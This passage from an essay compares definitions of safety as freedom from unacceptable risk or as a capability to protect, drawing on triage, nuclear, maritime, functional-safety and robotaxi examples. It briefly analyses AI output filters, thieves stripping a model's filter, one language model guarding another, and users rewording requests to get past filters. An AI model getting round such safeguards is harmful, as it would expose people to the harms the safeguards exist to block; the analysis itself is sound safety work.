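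| Detect it | An alert appears when the ranking doesn't fit the vital signs | The nurse compares the ranking with the patient | Staff can report mistakes without fear of blame |
| Stop it from taking effect | The software accepts a correction in one step | The nurse moves the patient up | Hospital rules give the nurse authority to overrule the tool |
| Limit the harm | A monitor sounds if a waiting patient gets worse | Someone looks again at everyone still waiting after half an hour | Extra doctors come in when the waiting room fills up |
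| Recover | The hospital can switch the tool off and use paper triage | Doctors treat the delayed patient and tell the family what happened | The vendor corrects the fault and warns other hospitals |

Sklet counts something as a barrier function only if it has a direct and significant effect on the accident. Anything less direct, such as the competence of the person who checks a repair, is a "risk influencing factor". By that test, the blame-free reporting in the social column isn't a barrier, because it does nothing for the patient who is waiting now. Sklet has good reason to be strict, since some people complain that almost anything can count as a barrier. But leaving out the social column would mislead, because the nurse's check depends on it. A reasonable solution is to treat the social defences as part of what keeps the nurse's check working and judge them by their effect on it. A hospital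 should therefore not count the nurse's training as a separate layer from the check.

Adding up layers also works only if they fail independently. Suppose the second look after half an hour catches half of the dangerous rankings. If it fails independently of the nurse's first check, the number of badly delayed patients falls from 2 a month to 1. But if the same tired nurse does both checks with the tool's ranking still on the screen, the second may miss the same patients as the first, and the number would stay at 2. Some industrial standards count a safeguard as a protection layer only if it is independent of the other layers.

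Official bodies disagree about whether protection includes removing the hazard itself. ISO/IEC treat inherently safe design as the best protective measure. Norwegian regulations distinguish "safe and robust solutions", which keep a dangerous situation from arising, from barriers, which deal with one that arises anyway. Under these regulations, a more accurate triage tool would not count as a barrier.

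### Security, resilience, model capability and "affirmative safety"

Security means protection against an adversary. Habli and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* both distinguish it from safety by intent, and the latter uses a message sent over a noisy line to show why the difference matters. The sender adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. If noise changes the message, the checksum no longer matches and the receiver notices. An attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum, so the sender also needs a secret key. Similarly, a nurse who catches 80% of the tool's accidental mistakes may catch a much smaller share of false complaints from people who have learned what to say to move up the queue.

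The IAEA says that there is no exact distinction between safety and security, and that safety concerns harm from radiation "whatever the cause". This fits the definition of safety as the capability to protect, since a patient needs protection from a wrong ranking whoever caused it. But a hospital that claims to protect patients from attackers must include attacks in its stated conditions and test for them.

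Resilience is the ability to cope with surprise. A protective capability covers a stated range of conditions, and robustness adds some margin around that range. Beyond that margin, staff rely on resilience, for example when a cyberattack and a flood close two neighbouring hospitals on the same day and nobody has a plan for both. Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *Safety II professionals*, want resilience engineering to change how safety specialists work. Their school thinks of safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, which is broader than protection from harm. Others use the word "resilience" more loosely. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop, described in *Science of Safe AI* (2025), named resilience as a key element of safety against adversaries, which combines resilience, safety and security.

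In AI, "capability" usually means what a model can do, such as rank patients or write code, whereas a protective capability belongs to the whole arrangement around the patient. The language models in Jarrett's experiment were often good at spotting the patient who would get worse, but that ability did not reliably protect patients, because a note about frequent visits could mislead the models. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but it does nothing to catch the ones it still makes unless someone has set it up to do so.

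The word "affirmative" causes a further confusion because it is used in two senses. Habli calls the protection definition "more affirmative" because it names something present. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a proposed burden of proof, under which the developer of a high-risk AI system must show a regulator that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds the regulator has set. One illustrative threshold is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major threat to global security from biological weapons made with AI.

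The developer therefore has to prove freedom from unacceptable risk. Protective capabilities count as evidence, since Wasil and colleagues would accept information security and the capacity to respond to emergencies as part of the developer's case. They also say it is not enough to show that some risks have been addressed to some extent. A regulator could still combine the two ideas by making developers prove that their protection works.

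### Why define safety by protection

The best reason to define safety as the capability to protect is that people can work out from the definition what to build. As Wasil and colleagues note, American reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. An engineer can check a design against that number but can't derive a design from it. The requirement to remove heat from the fuel after a shutdown leads much more directly to pumps, pipes and a source of water.

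The main advantage of the freedom definition is that it leaves the means open. Sklet's distinction between function and system lets the capability definition keep much of that advantage. A regulator can require that heat be removed, or that no critically ill patient wait more than half an hour to be seen, and let the plant or the hospital choose how. Builders still lose some choice, because they may have to provide a protective function even after eliminating the hazard that made it necessary.

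Protection also covers hazards that nobody has quantified. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI were still too undeveloped for good quantitative analysis. Nuclear engineers have long had a similar difficulty with underground radioactive waste stores, because nobody can reliably predict the dose people will receive in the distant future. Assessors may then use what the IAEA calls safety indicators, some of which measure how well the protective provisions perform.

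Protection can help even against a hazard that nobody has recognized, such as the "frequent visitor" label before Jarrett's experiment. If a hospital had measured the vital signs of everyone still waiting after half an hour, it would have caught some of the resulting mistakes, because that check works regardless of why a patient was ranked low. PSA asks for robust barriers for much the same reason, since no company can be sure it has foreseen every accident.

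Without an estimate of risk, though, nobody can say how much protection is enough. Habli's second definition still includes the words "unacceptable risk", so someone has to decide what is acceptable. Protective measures also have drawbacks. A nurse who checks the waiting room every ten minutes has less time to treat patients, and Habli warns against safety measures that unjustly limit people's freedom or worsen existing inequalities.

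### When activity passes for protection

If safety is something an organisation has, people may point to the organisation's activities as proof of it. Andrew Rae and David Provan (2019) describe how this happens in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. They use "safety work" for activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, and "the safety of work" for the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mostly a performance. Because the safety of work is so hard to measure, people use evidence of safety work in its place.

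In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan and Rae (2020) told workplace inspectors that safety depends directly on the workplace, the people nearby, how workers do the task and the tools they have. Risk assessments, training sessions and accident statistics can affect safety only through further steps. A training session, for example, has to change what someone knows, and that has to change how they act on the job. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product. Workers at another company told Provan that they reported only what they couldn't hide, so the company's incident reports would have made its work look safer than it was.

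In the hospital, the equivalent would be a course on not trusting the triage tool too much. Managers can show an inspector that every nurse has completed it, but if the nurses still catch only half of the tool's mistakes at night, patients are no better protected than before.

Read strictly, the protection definition excludes measures that don't work, because they give no capability to protect. In practice, measures that are seldom needed give people few chances to see whether they work, while forms and certificates are always available. The freedom definition has a similar weakness, since a hospital can go months without a serious injury through luck, but a count of injured patients at least measures harm, which is what matters.

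Rae and Provan don't conclude that organisations should stop doing safety work. Some of it prevents injuries, and without it organisations could not convince regulators and customers that they were doing enough. But nobody knows which parts help. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals often couldn't state the objective of their own tasks. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2020) also criticises researchers for producing many methods for managing safety but little evidence for preferring any of them. A hospital can't wait for that evidence, but it can measure how many wrong rankings its nurses catch before and after the course.

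## Cases in which the two definitions give different answers

In an ordinary hospital, fewer patients are badly delayed when nurses catch more of the triage tool's wrong rankings. More protection brings lower risk there, so the example can't show whether safety consists in the protection or in the low risk. Showing that requires cases where the risk is acceptable without protection or unacceptable despite it.

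| | Working protection | No protection |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | A chemical plant with good alarms, relief valves and a trained crew | A wooden spoon |
| Unacceptable risk | A soldier in good body armour under heavy fire | A chemical plant with no safety systems that has never had an accident |

Under both definitions, the guarded plant is safe and the unguarded plant, despite its clean record, is unsafe. The definitions can give different answers for the spoon and the soldier.

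### The spoon and the soldier

A wooden spoon can hardly hurt anyone, so nobody provides protection against it. It is safe under the freedom definition but not under the protection definition, if that is taken literally, because no means of protection exists.

Safety doesn't require that anyone has provided protection. Suppose one toymaker replaces a small battery that children might swallow with a wind-up spring, and a second produces the same wind-up toy without ever having thought of using a battery. It would be absurd to call one toy safe and the other unsafe because of what their makers once considered. A defender of the protection definition could argue that the first toy's harmless design is itself protection, since ISO/IEC count removing a hazard as a protective measure, and the best kind. That argument doesn't cover the second toy, because its maker had no hazard to remove.

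A defender of the capability definition can weaken it to say that a thing is safe if it has whatever protection its hazards require. A spoon then counts as safe, because its hazards require none. This is a sensible definition, but we need the freedom definition to tell which hazards require protection.

The soldier's armour works exactly as its makers promise, but the soldier may still have a 1 in 20 chance of dying that day. People would call the soldier well protected but not safe. Habli's wording can accommodate this, because it requires protection "from unacceptable risk of harm", and armour that leaves an unacceptable risk has not protected the soldier from it. On this strict reading, anything that is safe under the protection definition is also safe under the freedom definition, and the two disagree only about things like the spoon. The strict reading is better than a looser one that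 accepts any protection that works as specified, because a hospital with very careful nurses could then count as safe even if its triage tool made so many mistakes that patients kept dying.

The two cases also differ in who is in danger. In a 2008 article in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, James Macpherson distinguishes safety as a cause from safety as a recipient. The spoon is safe as a cause, since it is unlikely to harm anyone, while the soldier is unsafe as a recipient. Armour does not protect the people the soldier shoots at. When people ask whether an AI model is safe, they nearly always mean safe as a cause, so the question is whether the people around it are protected.

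### Luck and low risk

Suppose the unguarded plant has a 2% chance of a fatal explosion each year. Its chance of getting through twenty years without one is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

Two out of three such plants would run for twenty years without an accident, but none would have been free from unacceptable risk at any point. Under the freedom definition, the lucky ones are therefore also unsafe, provided that one applies the definition to the risk and not to the number of accidents. If safety were defined as the absence of accidents, the lucky plants would count as safe until they had one.

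Bad luck can mislead people too. Suppose engineers put the yearly chance of an explosion at the guarded plant at 1 in 100,000, and it explodes the following week. Neighbours will say that it was never safe. They are probably right, though the explosion alone doesn't prove it. Say that before the explosion there was a 99% chance that the engineers' figure was correct and a 1% chance that the plant was really as dangerous as the unguarded one. The explosion could have come about in either case:

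Figure correct: 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00001

Plant really dangerous: 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

The plant is now about twenty times as likely to have been dangerous all along as to have been as safe as the engineers said. The chance that it was dangerous has risen from 1% to about 95%, leaving a 5% chance that the engineers were right and the neighbours were very unlucky.

A site's risk is truly low only if little there could explode or working protections contain the danger, and neither is true of a site that has merely been lucky. People who care only about risk therefore have a reason to look for protection, even though they don't define safety as protection.

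### A weak AI model and a guarded one

If 1,000 people a year ask an AI model to help them break into a hospital's computers, a weak model might be so bad at programming that it gives useful help to only one of them. A powerful model could help all 1,000, but its safeguards, such as a filter on its outputs, might prevent it from helping 999. With each model, one attacker a year gets help, so the risk is the same if the attacks do equal damage.

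Under the freedom definition, the two models are equally safe or equally unsafe. Under a literal protection definition, only the powerful model can be safe, so a developer could make an unsafe model safe by making it far more dangerous and then adding a filter. That can't be right, because something that poses little risk, like the spoon, doesn't need a guard to be safe.

Still, the two models would respond differently to theft and to upgrades. If a thief copies the powerful model and removes the filter, the number of attackers who get help could rise from one to 1,000. A stolen copy of the weak model would be no more useful than the original. But if someone trains the weak model further or connects it to better tools, it may start helping 100 attackers, and it has no filter to stop them. Developers have cited both limited capability and filters to argue that their models are safe.

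A model's weakness also lowers only the risks that require skill to cause. In the emergency department, a weak model is dangerous because it ranks more patients wrongly.

### Three nuclear plants

Möller, Hansson and Peterson hold that safety depends partly on how well founded a risk estimate is. They also considered whether safety depends on control, meaning how reliably a person's actions affect the probability or severity of harm. Many people would feel less safe in an aircraft whose pilot could not switch off the autopilot, which suggests that control is part of safety.

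Their counterexample uses three nuclear plants. One runs almost automatically. Another needs frequent decisions from staff who are poorly trained. The last is much less automated than today's plants but has staff as good as any human beings could be. The automatic plant is safer than the badly staffed one, and it is also safer than the one with excellent staff, because no human being can make adjustments as fast as an automatic system. The argument runs as follows:

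1. If control were part of safety, giving people more control over a plant would make it safer.
2. People have more control over the two manual plants than over the automatic one.
3. The manual plants are nevertheless less safe, because human mistakes make an accident more probable.
4. Where more control does make a plant safer, it does so by making harm less probable or less severe.
5. Control is therefore often a cause of safety, but it is not part of what safety is.

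The first three steps are weaker than they look, because the plants differ in the probability of an accident as well as in control. Control might still be part of safety but count for less than probability. In the same way, severity is part of risk, yet flying can be safer than cycling although a plane crash is worse than a fall from a bicycle. Isolating control would require two plants with the same probability and severity of harm, and equally good evidence for both figures, where the operators can intervene at only one. It is hard to see why that plant would be safer, since the figures already account for any harm the operators could prevent. The argument depends on the fourth step, which states this point in general terms.

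A supporter of the protection definition could accept all of this but reply that protection is different from human discretion. The automatic plant is the best protected of the three because its systems reliably shut it down. The poorly trained staff have many decisions to make but little ability to prevent an accident. On this view, the example shows only that letting people intervene is a poor substitute for protection that works.

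One objection is that "protection that works" now just means whatever makes harm less probable or less severe. If so, the protection definition means the same as the freedom definition.

The rejoinder is half right. Reliable protection does improve safety by reducing the probability of harm, but the two are not the same quantity. Suppose one plant overheats once in ten years and has a shutdown system that fails once in 1,000 times. A second plant, with a simpler reactor, overheats once in 10,000 years and has no shutdown system. The yearly probability of an accident is the same at both:

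With shutdown system: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

Without: 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001

Now suppose that the designers overlooked a fault that makes either plant overheat once in a hundred years. If the shutdown system copes with this fault as well as with the others, the figures become

With shutdown system: (0.1 + 0.01) × 0.001 = 0.00011

Without: 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101.

The risk has risen by a tenth at the protected plant and by a factor of a hundred at the simpler one. But the designers could just as well have been wrong about the shutdown system. If it actually fails one time in ten, the risk at the protected plant is a hundred times higher than they thought, while the risk at the simpler plant is unchanged. So protection limits the harm from misjudging how often danger arises, but leaves the plant vulnerable to mistakes about the protection itself. A plant with both a simple reactor and a shutdown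 system would be safer than either.

### The unsinkable ship

The *Titanic* is the best-known case of relying on one barrier. As Hansson recounts in *Safe Design*, the ship had sixteen watertight compartments and could stay afloat with four of them flooded. People therefore believed it could not sink, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Some 1,500 people died when it sank in April 1912.

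Hansson asks what an engineer should do if a shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an almost unsinkable ship. The estimated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they are expected to save. The same money would save far more people elsewhere, so by this calculation the lifeboats should be left out. Hansson says a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and if it is, the result may be a disaster.

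Hansson argues that adjusting the number, the usual way to deal with doubt about it, won't work here because it is difficult to see how a calculation could correct accurately for the possibility of its own error. Builders have long handled this problem with safety factors. A safety factor of 2 for a bridge means designing it to carry twice the greatest load it should ever meet, partly to allow for unknown failure mechanisms and design mistakes. Sweden follows the same thinking in its plan for nuclear waste, which is to put the waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock, although the usual standards of risk analysis would not require all of these barriers.

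Macpherson replies to an argument of this kind by Möller, Hansson and Peterson, who took the practice of adding an extra barrier against a very unlikely failure as evidence that safety includes more than probability and harm. Macpherson defines safety by the probability of losing something of value, and gives two other reasons to add a barrier when safety matters a great deal. Engineers know that they may have made a mistake in calculation or construction, and that even a correct low probability is not zero.

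The second reason can't justify the lifeboats. The figure of a billion dollars per life already accounts for the small chance of sinking. If a risk above zero were enough to justify a safety device, no ship could ever have too many of them, because no risk is ever zero.

The possibility of a mistake is a better reason, and some invented numbers show how far it goes. Suppose the lifeboats cost $4 million over the ship's life and would save 2,000 people if it sank, and the analysis puts the chance of sinking at 1 in 500,000. The expected number of lives saved is 0.004, which gives $1 billion per life. Now add a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the ship really has a 5% chance of sinking:

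0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.000002 ≈ 0.0005

The lifeboats can now be expected to save one life, at a cost of $4 million. HSE's old guidance for chemical sites could have required a company to pay that much. So Macpherson is right that one can defend the lifeboats without making uncertainty a separate part of safety.

But the 1% is a guess, like the walker's 10% for the rotten bridge. If the chance of a bad mistake is only 1 in 10,000, the cost rises to about $290 million per life, and the lifeboats look like a waste of money again. An engineer can follow Hansson's advice without making such a guess.

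The argument for adding barriers also needs a limit, which Hansson doesn't give. The calculation behind the lifeboats may be wrong too, and so may the one behind a second set. It is reasonable to stop when a new barrier would depend on the same assumptions as the existing ones. The first lifeboats help if the designers were wrong about the hull, but a second set of the same design, hung from the same deck, would probably fail in the same storm. Barriers can also lead people to take more risks. Hansson notes that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, and a captain who trusts the hull may be less careful about ice.

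The protection definition alone doesn't determine whether the ship needs lifeboats. The watertight hull already protects the passengers, so lifeboats are necessary only if the ship must protect them even when the hull fails. Likewise, someone using the freedom definition would leave the lifeboats out only if they accepted the low estimate without question. The case is therefore more a reason not to apply either definition to a single number than a conflict between the two.

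### Freedom that would survive small changes

The lucky plant, the stolen model and the ship all look free from harm as things stand, but would not be if one fact were different. This suggests a third definition, in which safety is freedom from harm that would survive small changes in circumstances. Under this definition, protection is valuable because it usually makes the freedom last, but it isn't required where the freedom would last anyway.

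Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition of political philosophy make a similar argument about freedom. A slave whose kind owner leaves them alone for years is still not free, they argue, because the owner could interfere at any moment. Freedom, for them, requires protection against interference. In *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026), Pettit stresses that the tradition was mainly concerned with free persons and only secondarily with free choices. A slave may make many choices without interference and still not be a free person. In the same way, a plant may operate for years without an accident and still not be safe.

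*Being Free, Feeling Free* describes a reply from Pettit's critics that resembles the rejoinder about the nuclear plants. They hold that freedom depends on how probable interference is, not on whether it is possible. If every possible interference counted, nobody would be free, since any group of strangers could gang up on anyone. Pettit has since clarified how to judge when people have enough protection, using everyday criteria such as the "eyeball test", which people pass if they can, with good reason, look others in the eye without fear or deference.

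The comparison between a boiler's neighbours and a slave fails because a boiler has no will. The slave's position is wrong because the slave lives by someone else's permission, even if the owner is certain never to interfere. Nobody lives by a boiler's permission, so its neighbours have nothing to complain about if it is certain never to explode. The comparison works better when other people control the protection. If managers can withdraw the nurse's check whenever money is short, patients depend on the managers' goodwill, and they may object to that even in a year when the check stays in place. But their objection is mainly about who has the power to decide, and they could make it even in a hospital where the risk was very low.

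Duncan Pritchard's "modal" account of risk is a more exact version of the third reading. In *Risk* (2015), he argued that the standard account, based on probability, misses one kind of risk, and he offered the modal account instead. On this account, an event's risk depends on how much would have to be different for it to happen. Philosophers describe this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A world is "close" if it differs little from the actual one, and an event is a high risk if it happens in a close world.

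Pritchard supports the account with an example of two bombs, each with a 1 in 14 million chance of going off. The first explodes if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. The second explodes only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen of England chooses to say a full sentence in Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard considers the lottery bomb far riskier, because it would explode if just a few balls fell differently, while the world would have to be very different for the other bomb to explode.

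This account gives sensible answers for all four cases in the table. No small change makes a spoon seriously dangerous. One stray bullet is enough to kill the soldier, and one leak or spark is enough to blow up the unguarded plant. The guarded plant would blow up only if there were a leak and the alarm, the valve and the crew all failed at the same time. The account also explains why people want a backup system even when the main one rarely fails, because without the backup, a single failure is enough to cause harm.

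### Where the third reading fails

The evidence that people think about risk in this way is mixed. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, asked 105 people to compare the two bombs. Participants tended to prefer the bomb with the horse, the football and the Polish, as Pritchard would expect, but most judged the two risks to be equal. Ebert and colleagues also doubt that the stated odds are believable. A bookmaker quoted them 5,000 to 1 on a football result like the one in the example. If the other two events are about as unlikely and all three are independent, the chance of that bomb exploding is about 1 in 125 billion. People who prefer it may not believe that its odds are the same as the lottery's.

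In *A unified theory of risk*, Hirvelä and Paterson (2024) respond to a related suggestion, that the preference is a mental shortcut based on how easily people can imagine each event. They point out that people usually abandon such shortcuts when they learn the relevant facts, yet the intuition about the bombs remains even though the example states the odds. This is a fair point, but only if people believe those odds.

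A more serious objection is that, on the modal account, anything that actually happens was at the highest possible risk of happening, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. Ebert and colleagues give the example of someone about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia, who wonders about the risk that the wall contains asbestos. If it does, the risk is as high as it can be. So the person can't conclude that the risk is low without first concluding that there is no asbestos, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need to ask about the risk.

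Grossi (2025) accepts and defends this result in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, arguing that someone who gets shot wasn't safe from being shot. Grossi also imagines a man who has lived for more than a month in a house with lethal nuclear waste buried in the garden. He is at high risk of dying of radiation poisoning whatever his evidence tells him, and it would be odd to add that the risk of the waste being there was low. Grossi concludes that there are two legitimate notions of risk, one about probability and one about what could easily happen, and that people confuse them.

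This view has some merit, because people do say after an accident that the victim was never safe. But hospitals and regulators have to judge safety beforehand. On the modal account, the guarded plant was certainly unsafe, even though there was a real 5% chance that it had merely been unlucky. An inspection could have shown it to be safe in advance only by ruling out the explosion. A defender can reasonably say that inspectors should make the best judgement their information allows, but that judgement would be an estimate based on evidence, much like the one they had before.

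The modal account also gives too little weight to probability. Grossi describes a compulsory lottery in which the person whose ticket is drawn is tortured. On the modal account, each person's risk is high however many tickets there are, because any ticket could easily be drawn. Hirvelä and Paterson give the example of a single uranium atom, which has less than a one in a billion chance of decaying within a year but could decay at any moment without anything else being different. Similarly, reducing the triage tool's wrong rankings from 5% to 0.05% would not lower patients' risk on this account if the remaining errors could happen just as easily. Yet that reduction would spare 99 out of every 100 patients whom the tool now ranks too low.

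Small risks don't add up on this account either. If an accident could happen in several ways, its modal risk is only as high as the risk of the easiest one. Ebert and colleagues note that this fits what they call checklist reasoning, the common habit of treating an outcome as low risk because each way it could come about is low risk. Some regulators reason like this when they disregard every risk below a fixed threshold. Ebert and colleagues are open to the idea that such practices need reform, and for safety they surely do. A plant with a thousand independent faults, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an explosion in a given year, has about a 1 in 100 chance of exploding that year.

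As a repair, Ebert and colleagues suggest judging an event by how abnormal it would be, that is, how much it would need a special explanation. An explosion at the guarded plant would need one, because somebody would have to find out why the alarm, the valve and the crew all failed, while an explosion at the unguarded plant would need little explanation. This avoids the problem with the asbestos, since abnormal things do happen, but small risks still don't add up to a larger one. Hirvelä and Paterson instead make risk depend on the worlds in which the harm happens, both how close they are and what proportion of all possible worlds they make up. Their version uses numbers again, and a single possible world no longer determines the risk.

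It is simpler for engineers to keep the probability and also work out how it would change if particular things went wrong, as with the overlooked fault in the two nuclear plants. They then have to choose which changes to consider, and they can't rely on a general measure of closeness to make that choice. For example, a thief might copy the powerful AI model, or a customer might retrain the weak one. Which change is smaller depends on how well the developer guards the first model and who has access to the second.

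## How each definition is turned into requirements

Engineers in the chemical, railway and machinery industries use a method called functional safety to work out what protection a limit on risk requires. Its main standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical and computer-based safety systems such as emergency shutdowns, fire detection and railway signals.

### From a tolerable risk to a working valve

In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. This includes a sensor that shuts down a boiler, but not a thick wall around the boiler, which protects people without responding to anything.

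Engineers use a hazard analysis to determine what the protection has to do and, separately, a risk assessment to determine how reliably it has to do it. In IEC's example, a pressure vessel could burst, so a particular valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, and it must reduce the risk by a factor of 150.

The reliability figure comes from a simple division. Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and would burst the vessel if nothing intervened. Engineers call such an event a demand on the protection. Suppose also that the tolerable rate of accidents is 0.00001 a year. Then

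0.1 × (probability of failure on demand) ≤ 0.00001,

so the protection may fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000. The standard doesn't set the tolerable rate. The company has to take that from somewhere else, such as a regulator's limits. Once it has done so, it can replace the limit on risk with a requirement for protection that has a definite function and a definite reliability.

IEC 61508 sorts these reliabilities into four safety integrity levels.

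| Level | Chance of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The vessel needs protection at the most reliable end of level 3. The level applies to the whole function, which a sensor, a controller and a valve perform together, so an excellent valve can't make up for a poor sensor.

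### When two layers fail together

A single device that fails only once in 10,000 demands is hard to build. Two layers that each fail once in 100 look much easier, and if they fail independently they are enough:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

But the same dust can clog both sensors, and the same technician can set both of them wrongly. Engineers call this common-cause failure and describe it by the share of failures that strike both layers at once. If that share is 10%, the sum changes:

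Both fail from one cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

Both fail separately: (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00008

Total ≈ 0.00108

With 0.1 demands a year, the accident rate is about 0.000108 a year, or 11 times the target, and the pair drops from the top of level 3 to level 2. A common-cause share of 1% would still put the accident rate at about twice the target. If the share stays at 10%, each layer has to fail about a tenth as often for the pair to meet the target.

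The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training document from an industry group, works through a realistic design with three pressure sensors and two shut-off valves. By its figures, one valve would fail about once in 100 demands, and two fully independent valves would fail together about once in 8,000. If 10% of valve failures have a common cause that affects both valves, they would fail together about once in 950 demands. Allowing for hidden faults that yearly tests miss, such as a valve leaking internally, cuts the whole system's risk reduction factor from 717 to 295.

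These calculations describe equipment that wears out. Protection can also fail because someone specified or designed it wrongly, and then it fails every time the same conditions arise. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% of the failures mainly to the specification and another 15% to design and implementation. Testing a thousand copies of a device can't establish the failure rate of a mistaken specification, because every copy contains the mistake. For software, the standard therefore calls for more rigorous development methods at higher integrity levels. The level is still a reliability target, but the developer largely has to show how carefully it worked.

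### The missing inputs for general-purpose AI

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) examines what happens when AI developers borrow these methods. Several of the numbers the methods need are missing for general-purpose models.

The rate of demands on an AI model is unknown because nobody has fixed what the model is for. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and Khlaaf points out that no one tries to certify a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving, where it describes the conditions in which a system should work. For an AI model, it would cover the application, the users, the ways into the system and the groups it could harm. The developer or its customer would carry out a separate risk assessment for each application.

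The probability of failure is missing too. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, but the design of a machine learning model determines how the model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf adds that setting a tolerable risk for each hazard is hard when the failures are new and nobody can quantify them.

The common-cause share is just as uncertain. If a developer uses one language model to guard another trained on much the same text, both may well misread the same requests, but there is no accepted figure for how often this happens.

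AI safeguards are also harder to specify than shutdown systems because they face demands more often. HSE restricts its simple equations for failure on demand to systems that face at most one demand a year. A filter on a popular chatbot may face 1,000 dangerous requests a day. If it failed on 1 in 10,000, it would let one through every ten days on average. Unlike the physical conditions that trigger a shutdown system, such as rising pressure, people looking for harmful answers will also reword their requests and try again.

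For a single, well-defined use, the method can still work. In the hospital example, the triage tool ranks ten critically ill patients too low each month, which makes ten demands on the staff. If the hospital can tolerate one badly delayed patient every two months, or 0.5 a month, the checks may miss at most 1 wrong ranking in 20. The nurse misses 1 in 5, and a second look after half an hour misses half of those the nurse missed. Even if the two checks fail independently, together they miss 1 in 10, so one patient a month is badly delayed. The hospital has to halve that number by improving the checks or the tool.

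### Design first, then guards, then instructions

Halving either the tool's wrong rankings or the share that the staff miss has the same effect, reducing the number to 0.5. But ISO/IEC rank inherently safe design above guards, and guards above information for users. Guards are for hazards that the designer can't reasonably remove or reduce enough, and information must not replace a safer design or a guard.

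The argument for built-in measures, that they last better, also applies to the calculation. A low rate of demands depends mostly on the product, while a low probability of failure on demand depends partly on future maintenance and staffing. That is a good reason to start with the design, but backup is still needed because, as the comparison of the two nuclear plants showed, a simple design without it is very vulnerable to a fault its designers overlooked.

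Suppose a developer is building an AI assistant for doctors that could order a fatal dose of a drug. Leaving out the ability to place orders would be inherently safe design. Software that blocks any dose above a set limit would be a guard. A notice telling doctors to check every dose would be information, and the developer shouldn't rely on it if either of the others is reasonably possible. For general-purpose models, removing the hazard is often harder, because the drug knowledge that makes a model useful to a doctor could also help a poisoner.

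This order also applies to machines that work closely with people. IEC's 2026 guide to collaborative safety keeps the same three steps and places the measures that people and machines carry out together mainly in the last two. A maker therefore can't rely on a nurse's care instead of making easy improvements to a tool.

ISO/IEC also warn that a measure to reduce one risk may create another that is intolerable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), for example, describes robotaxis that stop when their software can't determine how to proceed. Stopping lowers the risk of a crash but can block a fire engine. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis obstructing them, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases had harmed someone, but they delayed crews and distracted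 them from the emergency.

In one case, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but hit them. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging them underneath it. Pulling over normally protects people, but a requirement to do it has to include checking whether anyone is under or beside the car.

### Requirements on results, means and management

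A regulator can set a limit on harm, require specific protections, or tell the company how to manage safety. Limits on harm follow from defining safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and required protections follow from defining it as the capability to protect. Management requirements make the company look for hazards and deal with them, but don't directly limit harm or specify protections.

| | Results | Means | Management |
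|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The car is at least as safe as a careful human driver | Every car has a rear-view camera | The company runs an audited system for finding and fixing hazards |
| What the builder may choose | Any method that works | Little beyond the details of the device | The product and its protection, but not whether to analyse them |
| What someone has to prove | That the risk is low enough | That the device is there and passes its test | That the company has the system and follows it |
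| How a company can evade it | By choosing a flattering comparison | By neglecting whatever the test leaves out | By writing documents that change nothing |

A company has many ways to make an automated vehicle look safer by choosing what to compare it with. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical company that compares a new robotaxi, driving in fair weather on empty city streets, with the average human driver. The human average includes driving in twelve-year-old cars, in snow, on dangerous rural roads and by some drunk drivers. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five.

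A low crash rate can also hide poor driving by the computer. If a company fits every robotaxi with automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, its fleet may crash less often than the average car even though the computer drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite Noah Goodall's estimate that early users of one driving automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off.

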